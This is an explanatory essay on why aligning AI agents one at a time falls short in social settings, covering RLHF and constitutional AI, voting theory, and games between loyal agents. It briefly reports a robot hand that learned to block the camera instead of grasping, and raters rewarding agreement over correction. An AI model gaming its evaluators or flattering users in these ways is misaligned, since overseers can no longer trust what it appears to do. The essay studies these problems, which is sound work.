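# Limits of aligning AI agents one at a time when they act in social settings

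## What value loading, RLHF and constitutional AI align

AI alignment means getting an AI system to act in line with what people want or value. In practice, it mostly deals with one system at a time. A developer trains a model towards some desired behaviour, then tests whether it follows instructions, tells the truth and refuses to help with harm. But AI agents, which take actions such as sending messages or placing orders, increasingly work among other agents. Each agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and the principals often want different things.

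The usual definitions of alignment leave open whether agents that each do what their principal wants will jointly produce a result that is good for everyone it affects. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes alignment as getting models to follow the requests, preferences and values "of humans or of humanity", and a system can follow those of humans without following those of humanity. How much the two can differ depends on what alignment methods adjust. The most relevant methods here are value loading, a problem philosophers posed before there were systems to try it on, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and constitutional AI, which developers use on working language models.

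### Value loading

Value loading means getting a chosen set of values into an AI system as its goals. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) illustrates the problem with a programmer who wants a "seed AI", an early system that will go on to improve itself, to promote happiness. In Bostrom's framework, the AI maximises expected utility. It assigns a utility to every possible world, weights each utility by how probable an action makes that world, and picks the action with the highest total. The programmer therefore needs a function that gives each possible world a utility in proportion to the happiness in it. This is hard to write because no programming language has "happiness" as a basic term. Defining it through other abstract human concepts doesn't solve the problem, because the definition must ultimately be written in arithmetic operators and memory addresses.

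Choosing a goal that is easy to program does not solve the value-loading problem. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of calculating as many digits of π as possible, which a programmer could write down but which would be unlikely to make a superintelligent system safe. The paper contrasts this with humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Pursuing that goal might turn out well, but nobody at the time knew how to code it.

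*Superintelligence 20*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, lists his candidate alternatives to writing an AI's values by hand: breeding digital agents by artificial selection, rewarding a learning system for behaving as people wish, letting it pick up values from experience much as humans seem to, or giving it temporary values and replacing them once its concepts are good enough. The notes also include Ernest Davis's objection that Bostrom made ethics look harder than it is. Davis argued that an AI skilled enough to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral. He suggested telling it to do nothing that a list of admirable people would seriously have disapproved of, choosing only people who are dead so that it couldn't influence them.

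Davis was mostly right about understanding. Language models learn a serviceable notion of happiness from ordinary text, without anyone having to define it in memory addresses. But his argument moves too quickly from knowing to obeying, because a system can represent what its makers meant and still pursue something else. Most of the work on language models has therefore gone into getting them to behave in line with values they can already describe.

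### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF does this by having people compare outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a model of that feedback, and optimising the AI system against the fitted model. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Training on those examples turned GPT-3, a general text predictor, into a rough assistant. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine of the assistant's responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

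A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. For two responses a and b to one prompt, the link between scores and choices is:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73% of being preferred, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(w) − r(l)) over all pairs, where r is the score, w is the response the rater preferred and l is the other.

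This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave each prediction the same, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they set the average score of the contractors' demonstrations to 0. A reward of 3 therefore ranks an answer only against other answers to the same prompt. It doesn't measure good done in the world, and the comparisons contain no information about whether the answer made anyone outside the exchange better off.

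In the last stage the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly PPO, short for proximal policy optimization) shifts the assistant towards responses that score well. Leaving aside an extra term that OpenAI added to preserve general language skills, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

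Here x is the prompt, y the response, π(y | x) the probability that the model in training gives that response, and π₀ the same probability under the model it started from. The second term is the penalty for departing from the starting model; its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports experiments with β = 0.05. At that value, a response that has become a thousand times more likely than it was at the start loses about 0.35 points of reward.

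The penalty is used because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people whose judgments it learned from. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the assistant's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. High scores for very different text may mean very little. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* fit this account, because runs with larger reward models benefited from a lower β, while runs with smaller ones did not.

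In the ideal solution to this objective, each response's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The training therefore reweights the answers to each prompt separately.

### Constitutional AI

RLHF needs many human labels, and outsiders can't learn much from them about what the model is being steered towards. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to replace the labels for harmlessness with a short written list of principles. They kept human labels for helpfulness, a detail that summaries of the method often omit.

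The first phase is self-critique and revision. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant names an app. The same model is then told to identify what was harmful in its reply, and it notes the invasion of privacy and the possible illegality. When told to rewrite the reply, it advises against getting into the wifi. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing at random from 16 principles each time, and then trained a fresh model on the revised answers.

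In the second phase, an AI produces the preference labels. The revised model writes two responses to a prompt, and a separate feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a given principle. One principle favours the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two options become the label. A reward model learns from these labels and from human comparisons for helpfulness, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF.

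Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than the RLHF versions at a given level of helpfulness, and it rarely dodged a question. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the test instructions told workers to prefer an explained refusal over an evasive one. The human labels behind the rival model came from an earlier period, when workers simply picked the less harmful answer and so often rewarded evasion. The critiques were also less reliable than the wifi example suggests. Many were inaccurate or overstated, and for large models skipping them made little difference to the harmlessness scores. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) formally states the condition for success, which is that the revision must score higher than the response it replaces. In these experiments it generally did, even after a poor critique.

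AI feedback tends to produce different errors from human feedback. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. People contradict one another and themselves, whereas a feedback model is more consistent, even when the principle it applies is wrong. "Low-bias" seems to understate the bias in human feedback, given that Casper and colleagues report skewed pools of raters at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the point about consistency holds.

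The word "constitution" now covers more than this procedure. Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc, for research, and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redo them. Companies later published documents meant to govern products. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, which, as Caputo notes, drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024. These documents set out what a model should do, whose instructions take priority and, in places, how to treat other AI agents. The 2022 method turns written principles into training data. A developer can use a similar method with a modern constitution, give the document to human raters, or grade a finished model against it. Publishing the document does not determine which of these the developer does. Even a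 long constitution addresses the conduct of only one model, including where it instructs that model to care about society.

### What the methods hold fixed

All three methods align a single system. In the RLHF objective, training changes only the policy π, and there is no term for a second agent with a different reward. Constitutional AI adds a feedback model, but that model is part of the training process and doesn't act in the same environment as the assistant.

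These methods also assume a single objective. Casper and colleagues describe the standard formalism, in which a single human's desires fit a single reward function, and note that it fails to match reality in several ways. One is that people disagree. In the InstructGPT data, the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the training combines their differing judgments into one score. It also assumes that the wishes behind that score are settled, though people change their minds.

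RLHF and constitutional AI both judge outputs one at a time. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", in which a prompt arrives, the model responds, the reward model scores the response and the episode ends. The model produces its response piece by piece, but nothing else happens while it writes. The next prompt comes from a dataset fixed in advance. The score cannot reflect whether a response would have led a competitor to retaliate, or whether ten thousand other users would have received the same advice on the same morning.

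Ouyang and colleagues at first had contractors mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". They switched to features that can be checked in the text itself, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. The decision was sensible, but it also shows that raters can only reward what they can see. Casper and colleagues describe a physical version of the problem, in which people rated a robotic hand from flat images and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object instead of grasping it.

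Value loading fits this description less well. A utility function over possible worlds covers everything in them, including other people's welfare, and an agent that maximised it well would have to predict how others respond. But one programmer still loads one goal into one AI. If a second agent with a different utility function acts in the same world, neither function alone determines the result.

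Nothing in the mathematics of RLHF or constitutional AI rules out concern for third parties. Raters may mark down a response that would hurt someone outside the conversation, and a constitution can require the model to consider everyone its actions affect. Developers can also train the model on longer tasks that involve tools and even other agents. These measures help when the harm is visible in the conduct of the one agent under review, but much less when each agent's conduct looks acceptable and the harm comes from their combined actions. For example, a rater who reviews one cover letter will not learn that the employer received 4,000 like it.

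Caputo compares models that apply principles to judges deciding cases. The analogy works well for constitutional AI, but a judge belongs to a court system, in which earlier rulings bind her and her own rulings constrain others. Neither RLHF nor constitutional AI makes one deployed model's decisions constrain another's in this way.

### One or many people, one or many systems

How much these fixed assumptions matter depends on who is delegating to whom. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies delegation arrangements by the number of human stakeholders, then by the number of AI systems.

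| Delegation | Human stakeholders | AI systems | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One | One | A student has a chatbot check an essay |
| Single/multi | One | Several | A firm sets a team of agents to build a website |
| Multi/single | Several | One | A family shares one household assistant |
| Multi/multi | Several | Several | Buyers and sellers each send an agent to negotiate |

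An institution counts as a "single" stakeholder if its members are so well organised that an AI system can treat it as one human. Critch and Krueger leave open when that assumption is fair. The number of systems is just as ambiguous, since a group of interacting programs may also look like one composite system.

Critch and Krueger observed in 2020 that technical safety research had mostly addressed the single/single case. They thought a working single/single system was unlikely to stay that way, because outsiders would want a share of control over any powerful system, its creators might disagree about how to use it, the creators could make money by selling copies, and rival groups would try to reproduce it. They call this the multiplicity thesis. Several companies now sell competing models that run as many copies, so the last two routes are already ordinary commerce.

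Critch and Krueger give both sides of the debate over whether that calls for new technical work. Optimists expect people whose individual systems behave well to solve the remaining problems by ordinary means. They can cite the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals, which came only 14 years after the scientific discovery behind it, and the internet's basic protocols, which volunteers with no formal hierarchy have run by rough consensus. Pessimists point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing parties' trading algorithms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets.

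Neither analogy settles much. Fourteen years is a long time in software, and the ozone negotiators knew what they were negotiating about. The crash is closer to the case at hand, and it shows competing programs jointly producing an outcome that none of their owners sought. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because it doesn't establish that each program was serving its owner well. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which side will prove right, but they make the value judgement that it is wise to think through the multi/multi case in technical detail before the world needs the answers.

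### Kinds of shared setting

Social settings differ in how the parties' goals relate, as well as in how many people and systems are involved. In a collaborative setting, the agents share a goal, such as debugging the same program. In a competitive one, what one agent gains another loses, as when two bidders want the same painting. Most interactions are mixed-motive, meaning the agents' goals partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both want a sale but disagree about the price.

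A setting is poorly structured when it lacks clear rules, monitoring, enforcement or assigned responsibility, regardless of how much the parties compete. Chess is highly competitive but well structured. If six friendly agents share a folder that they can all edit, the setting is poorly structured when nobody records who changed what and nobody is in charge of the folder. Their work can go wrong even if they have no conflicts of interest.

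An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. It can still be bad for everyone involved. In a social dilemma, each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. Training an agent to serve its principal more faithfully does not by itself remove the dilemma, because the faithful choice may be the one that causes it.

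Composition is the question of whether a property of each agent also holds of the group they form. Some properties carry over. For example, if every car in a queue is blue, the queue is blue. Others do not, since a queue does not move faster just because every driver in it is in a hurry. The definition of alignment does not determine whether a group of aligned agents is itself aligned, because that depends on what the agents' principals want from one another and on the rules under which the agents interact.

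## One system serving people who disagree

A popular chatbot has millions of users, and its developer usually trains one model for all of them. This is multi/single delegation, and it causes difficulties even when only one AI system is involved, because RLHF merges the judgments of raters who disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions from their members' preferences, treats any procedure that merges conflicting judgments as a voting rule. RLHF therefore contains a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose.

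### The voting rule inside RLHF

Developers pool raters' comparisons anonymously, so the reward model is trained without information about who preferred what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that, under certain conditions, a model trained this way ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks below it.

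Suppose 100 raters rank three responses to the same prompt, and a response earns two points for each first place and one for each second place. Sixty raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40 rank B over C over A. A earns 120 points, B earns 140, and C earns 40. B wins, although 60 raters prefer A to B.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model reaches the same ranking without counting points. The training loss is lowest when each response's predicted total wins equal its actual total. A response that won more comparisons overall than a rival therefore gets a higher score, even if it lost to that rival directly. For these 100 raters, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 points above A and 1.5 points above C.

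| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions add up to the right total for each response but are wrong for every pair. No set of scores could match all three shares, because A would need a higher score than B to win 60% of their comparisons, but a lower one because B beats C more often than A does.

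The next stage of training widens the gap. The ideal solution weights each response by e^(r/β), so a lead of 0.3 points at β = 0.05 multiplies B's odds against A by about 400. An assistant that had given the two answers equally often would almost stop giving A.

B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. Borda count favours answers that most people can accept over answers with strong but divided support, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness. The effect of C is harder to defend. If the raters had seen only A and B, A would have won 60 to 40, but adding C, which all 100 raters like less than B, makes B the winner. The result therefore depends partly on which responses the developer happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, which can also shift the scores.

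The Borda proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, so changing the score of one response also changes the scores of others. Such a model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second, a mistake that no standard voting rule makes. Many developers also label each pair by majority vote among raters and discard the size of the majority. Training on those labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat by majority. In the example, A beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so this step would change the winner from B to A. Deployed chatbots therefore do not necessarily follow Borda count, but a developer who treats disagreement as noise to clean up is still choosing between voting rules.

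### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the welfare of 80 richer students by one unit each and raises the welfare of 20 poorer students by 50 units each, for a total loss of 80 units and a total gain of 1,000. The raters report only which answer they prefer, so their labels would be the same if the poorer students gained just one unit each and the loss exceeded the gain. Even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, show which answer gives higher average welfare.

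The problem is milder when disagreement is random noise that affects every response in the same way, because the reward model then ranks responses by average welfare. Ignoring how strongly people feel also prevents a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result.

Raters can still manipulate Borda count by lying about their rankings. If the 60 raters who favour A pretend to rank B last, the totals become 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, and A wins. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) consider misreporting a minor issue for today's chatbots but expect it to matter more as AI systems make decisions that people have a stake in.

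One partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic data in which half the labels reflected helpfulness and half harmlessness, with the two kinds left unmarked. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The best version of the new model did so for 13.4% when they judged each response by the low end of its range, but for 32.1% when they did not. The new model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The new model detected the unmarked disagreement in its training data, but that conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, and the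 test covered reward models rather than finished chatbots.

### What the impossibility theorems establish

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that no democratic form of RLHF could align a system with everyone. The argument rests partly on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. The theorem assumes that there are at least three options, that each person can rank them all consistently, and that the rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. It then shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

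- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- If the group ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it ranks X above Z.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Borda count breaks the condition about X and Y, which is why adding C could change the order of A and B.

Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's proof that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also guarantee at least two people control over their own private matters. Suppose an office assistant can tell one crude joke a day, to Ann, to Ben or to nobody. Ann would most like nobody to hear it, but would rather hear it herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would most like Ann to hear it, but would rather hear it himself than have nobody hear it. If each of them decides whether to hear the joke, Ann's decision rules out telling her and Ben's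 rules out telling nobody. That leaves telling Ben, but both of them would rather the assistant told Ann.

Mishra concludes from this that any agent built with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension", but the theorems prove only that no rule can meet the conditions for every possible set of preferences. A given rule may still meet them for the people who actually use a system. For example, Ann and Ben's conflict disappears if each cares only about their own jokes. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so it does not rule out methods that also measure how strongly people feel, and it does not imply that all rules are equally bad. Mishra also recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use and build systems for particular groups of users. These recommendations are more modest and don't depend on the stronger conclusion.

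### Choosing the rule openly

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) treat Arrow's theorem as a reason to choose a voting rule carefully. To avoid giving control to one person or a small group, a designer has to let the group's ranking of two options depend on how people rank the other options. Many reasonable rules do this, and they can pick different winners. In one example with 23 voters, four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, chooses A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority when majorities conflict, chooses B.

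They want developers to make this choice deliberately, and also to decide deliberately whom to ask and in what form. A developer could select raters the way organisers select members of a citizens' assembly, so that the raters represent the people the system will affect. Constitutional AI needs similar decisions, because someone has to determine whose principles go into the constitution.

Among those 23 voters, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Halpern and colleagues describe a rule for such cases, called a maximal lottery, which assigns each option a probability and then picks one at random. Here it would pick A about 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. When one option beats every other by majority, as A does among the 100 raters, the lottery always picks it. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It trains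 a model whose responses raters would prefer at least half the time over those of any other model. If raters choose according to the formula used in RLHF and each makes one comparison, no other method has a meaningfully better worst-case guarantee for average welfare than Nash learning.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending collective decisions to all of AI development, including whether to build a system at all, what data to collect and what to optimise. It suggests that a deliberative council with expert advice could decide how much weight to give each group's preferences. The proposal is conceptual, and somebody would still have to choose the council's members.

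### Who gains and who loses

Publishing a rule is more useful if people can see how it would treat them. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They estimated what each person cared about from that person's choices, then calculated how well the person would do under each rule compared with picking options at random.

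The chatbot data covered 2,387 people. Each of three methods left some of them worse off than random: ordinary RLHF, a rule that maximised average welfare, and a "random dictatorship", which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. Another rule maximised average welfare but let nobody fall below a set floor. This protected the people who would otherwise have lost out, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from accommodating a small number of people whose preferences, when met, lowered everyone else's welfare.

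In this analysis, RLHF behaves on average like a system that answers each question by asking a random rater. This differs from Borda count because the modelled system chooses between two options with the probabilities its scores predict, and isn't trained further to favour the highest-scoring option. The welfare figures also depend on a simple model of preferences, in which each feature of an option adds to or subtracts from its value. They measure agreement with people's choices, which is different from how well their lives go. Still, the comparison shows that the average can be good even when some people lose out, and that a designer can protect those people and estimate the trade-off in advance.

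The conflicts were also sharper in the trolley and chatbot data, where people often wanted opposite things. In the kidney and food data, they mostly agreed on which features counted in favour of a recipient but disagreed about how much each should count.

### Whether preferences are the right target

A fair voting rule can still produce a bad result if the preferences it combines are a poor guide to what the system should do. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) and argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. For example, an AI that marks exams should apply the marking scheme even if every student would prefer a higher grade. This could reduce disagreement, since people who want different grades may still agree on how an examiner should behave. But they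 may disagree about the role too, and then the negotiation needs a way to settle that.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, doubt that negotiation is enough. They argue that even coherent preferences with local support can harm a society, and that negotiating with people who hold harmful values may end up endorsing those values. For example, where bribery is routine, an assistant trained on local approval might help arrange bribes. They also note that raters tend to reward agreement over correction, although people say they want accurate and honest answers.

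Their alternative is a minimum standard that no vote can override. The system should be competent at solving the user's problem, but it must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. It may refuse a request, but it may not lie to get a better result, even for the user's own good. Beyond this standard, they leave wide room for people to make different trade-offs.

The floor would prevent some harms that voting permits, but people would still have to make collective choices. What counts as lawful depends on who makes the laws. Kazeev and Phan concede that a system with absolute standards of honesty would lose its users to a less honest one, so they settle for a standard higher than that of the surrounding society. They measure competence by the user's goal, which doesn't settle what the system should do when two users' goals conflict.

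### Giving each person a system

Personalisation avoids much of the pooling problem. The 60 raters who prefer A could receive A, and the 40 who prefer B could receive B. The college-admissions chatbot could tell poorer students about the Pell Grant without mentioning it to everyone else.

Developers rarely have enough data to train a separate model for each user. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few common components of people's preferences, then use a handful of comparisons to estimate how much weight each user gives them. A small add-on to the shared model can then adapt it to that user. Coarser approaches train one reward model for each group of similar raters. The system can use the one that best fits the user, or show answers from several side by side.

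A personalised system may keep showing people what they already believe, so some researchers want limits on how far it can adapt. Personalisation also can't help when one decision applies to everyone, as when a hospital has one kidney and two patients. It works best when one person's answer makes little difference to anyone else. But an agent that acts in the world affects other people too, and its user's aims may clash with those of other agents' users.

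## Why agents that each serve their user well can produce a bad result

Suppose developers solved individual-level alignment completely, so that every agent knew exactly what its principal wanted and always chose the action that best served those wishes. In game-theory notation, agent i would maximise u_i, the utility its principal gets from the outcome. The result could still be bad for every principal, because u_i depends on what all the agents do and agent i controls only its own actions.

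### A prisoner's dilemma between loyal agents

Two university labs, A and B, share a computing cluster, and each has an agent that books time on it. An agent can request the hours its lab needs or pad the request to crowd out the other lab. If both request honestly, each lab gets a payoff of 3. If only one pads, its lab gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both pad, many of the booked hours go unused and each lab gets 1. The table gives lab A's payoff first.

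| | B's agent is honest | B's agent pads |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's agent pads | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B's agent is honest, lab A's agent can get 5 by padding or 3 by being honest. If lab B's agent pads, lab A's agent can get 1 by padding or 0 by being honest. Padding is better in both cases, and the same is true for lab B's agent. Both therefore pad, which is the game's only equilibrium, and each lab gets 1 when it could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they would call being honest "cooperating" and padding "defecting".

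Both agents have understood and obeyed their labs. Both labs would do better if their agents sometimes made mistakes. If each agent wrongly made an honest request 10% of the time, each lab would average 1.29 instead of 1. Lab A could raise its own average to 1.40 by repairing its agent, which would lower lab B's to 0.90. Lab B would then have a reason to repair its agent too, which would return both labs to 1. Each repair brings one agent closer to its lab's wishes, but the two repairs together leave both labs worse off.

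*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a general version of this argument. It separates failures of control, in which an agent doesn't act on its principal's preferences, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents don't work well together. An agent has perfect individual alignment if it ranks all outcomes and gambles over outcomes exactly as its principal does. It has perfect individual capability if it always finds the best reply to what the others do. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when two agents have both, the only equilibrium of their game can lose almost all the welfare at stake.

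They measure the loss as the best achievable average payoff minus the actual average, divided by the difference between the principals' best and worst possible payoffs. For the two labs, this is (3 − 1) / (5 − 0), or 40%. If the payoffs were 101, 100, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both agents would still defect, and the loss would be 98%.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can approach 100% even as the agents' goals become almost identical. The traveller's dilemma shows how. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each principal receives that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the principal whose agent named it and minus 2 for the other. The principals' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so both mostly want high numbers. But if both agents name 100, either could get its principal 101 by naming 99 instead. The same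 reasoning applies at each lower number until both name 2, so the only equilibrium gives each principal 2 instead of 100.

These results show that such games exist, but not how common they are. Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten possible outcomes each, varying one measure at a time. The principals' average welfare rose with individual alignment, and in these small games alignment mattered more than capability. Better individual alignment therefore usually helps, though not in the prisoner's dilemma.

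### Agents that also care about others

An obvious reply is that the labs' agents are too single-minded. Suppose that each agent instead maximises u_i + a·u_j, where u_j is the other lab's payoff and a is the weight the agent gives it. When a = 0 the agent is purely loyal, and when a = 1 it counts both labs equally. The labs receive the same payoffs as before, but the agents now value the outcomes differently:

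| | Value of being honest | Value of padding |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent is honest | 3 + 3a | 5 |
| The other agent pads | 5a | 1 + a |

An agent does best by being honest with an agent that pads if 5a is at least 1 + a, so a must be at least 1/4. It does best by being honest with an honest agent if 3 + 3a is at least 5, so a must be at least 2/3. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) distinguishes two reasons to defect: greed, the hope of exploiting a cooperator, and fear of a partner who defects. Concern for the other lab removes the fear motive once a reaches 1/4, but the greed motive remains until a reaches 2/3.

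Between those values, each agent wants to do the opposite of the other. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Moderate concern raises the labs' combined payoff, but it can leave one lab worse off than when both agents padded. At a = 1/2, there are two equilibria in which one agent pads and the other is honest. The combined payoff rises from 2 to 5, but the honest agent's lab gets 0. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses at random, being honest two-thirds of the time, and each lab averages about 2.56.

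Once a is above 2/3, two caring agents are both honest, and each lab gets 3. But a lab does better with a loyal agent, whichever kind the other lab uses. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other agent is loyal, and 5 instead of 3 if the other agent is caring. If each lab can choose its agent, the labs therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma that their agents faced, and two loyal agents leave each lab with 1. If a lab valued the other's success, its payoffs should have included that from the start, and a perfectly aligned agent would already act on it.

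The thresholds also assume that the labs measure their payoffs in the same unit. Doubling all of lab B's payoffs would not change any of its choices, but it would double lab B's influence on the other agent. Sourbut and colleagues find a related problem with agents that are perfectly aligned and cooperate perfectly. Such agents will reach an outcome that nobody could improve for one principal without hurting another, but it has the highest total welfare only if the agents' payoffs preserve the relative sizes of the principals' stakes.

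How much agents must care about others' payoffs to avoid a bad result varies greatly between games. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a multiple, α, of everyone's total payoff to each player's own. A game's "selfishness level" is the smallest α that makes the outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. The two labs' game has a selfishness level of 2, because an agent that pads against an honest one gains 2 while reducing the total by 1. An α of 2 is equivalent to giving the other lab's payoff a weight of a = α / (1 + α), or 2/3, relative to the agent's own lab's. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the same measure.

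A larger group can lower or raise the threshold. Suppose that when an agent cooperates, its own principal loses 1 and every other principal gains 2. In a group of two, each agent must weight the other principal by at least 1/2. In a group of eleven, a weight of 1/20 on each of the others is enough, because more people benefit. The threshold rises with group size if the group instead doubles everyone's contributions and splits the proceeds equally. In a group of two, an agent then need not give the other principal any weight, while in a group of ten it must weight each of the others by at least 4/9.

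Apt and Schäfer find that the selfishness level is infinite when users share a resource that overuse damages, and in two standard models of competing firms. This means that no weight below a = 1 makes the best outcome an equilibrium. At the best level of total use, a slight increase barely reduces the group's total payoff but still benefits the user who makes it. Partial concern can still get close to the best outcome. Suppose ten users share a resource, and each one's payoff is its own use multiplied by one minus everyone's total use. In equilibrium, purely loyal agents get about 33% of the highest possible total payoff, and agents with a = 1/2 get about 92%.

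If all drivers on a road network took into account the delay they caused others, they would avoid all the congestion that selfish route choices add. But *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) notes that when only some drivers do this, congestion can be worse than if all were selfish. Its main result is that altruism does help on series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side.

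### One goal for every agent

A more thorough solution is to give all the agents the same goal, such as the total welfare of everyone affected. The best joint plan is then always an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the total above its maximum by doing something else. This removes the prisoner's dilemma, since padding lowers the labs' combined payoff. However, there can still be other equilibria with a lower total.

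Suppose two relief agents must each choose one of two flooded towns. They do 10 units of good if they split up and 4 if they go to the same town. Either way of splitting up is an equilibrium, but without contact neither agent can tell which town the other will choose. If each flips a fair coin, they split up half the time and average 7. This is also an equilibrium, because when one agent flips a coin, the other expects 7 from either town and cannot do better by itself.

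If the agents are identical copies of a deterministic program and have the same information, they do worse, because they go to the same town and achieve only 4, however well they understand the problem. Either would gain by switching alone, but any reasoning that made one switch would make the other switch too. Random numbers can help the copies choose different towns, but if each goes north with probability p, the average is 4 + 12p(1 − p), which is at most 7.

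Anything that distinguishes the copies solves the problem. For example, the agent with the lower serial number could go north. Communication also works. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that one agent can announce what it will do and the others can adapt, and that none of them has a reason to lie. If two copies announce the same town at the same time, they can each pick again at random until their choices differ. Their picks would match ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

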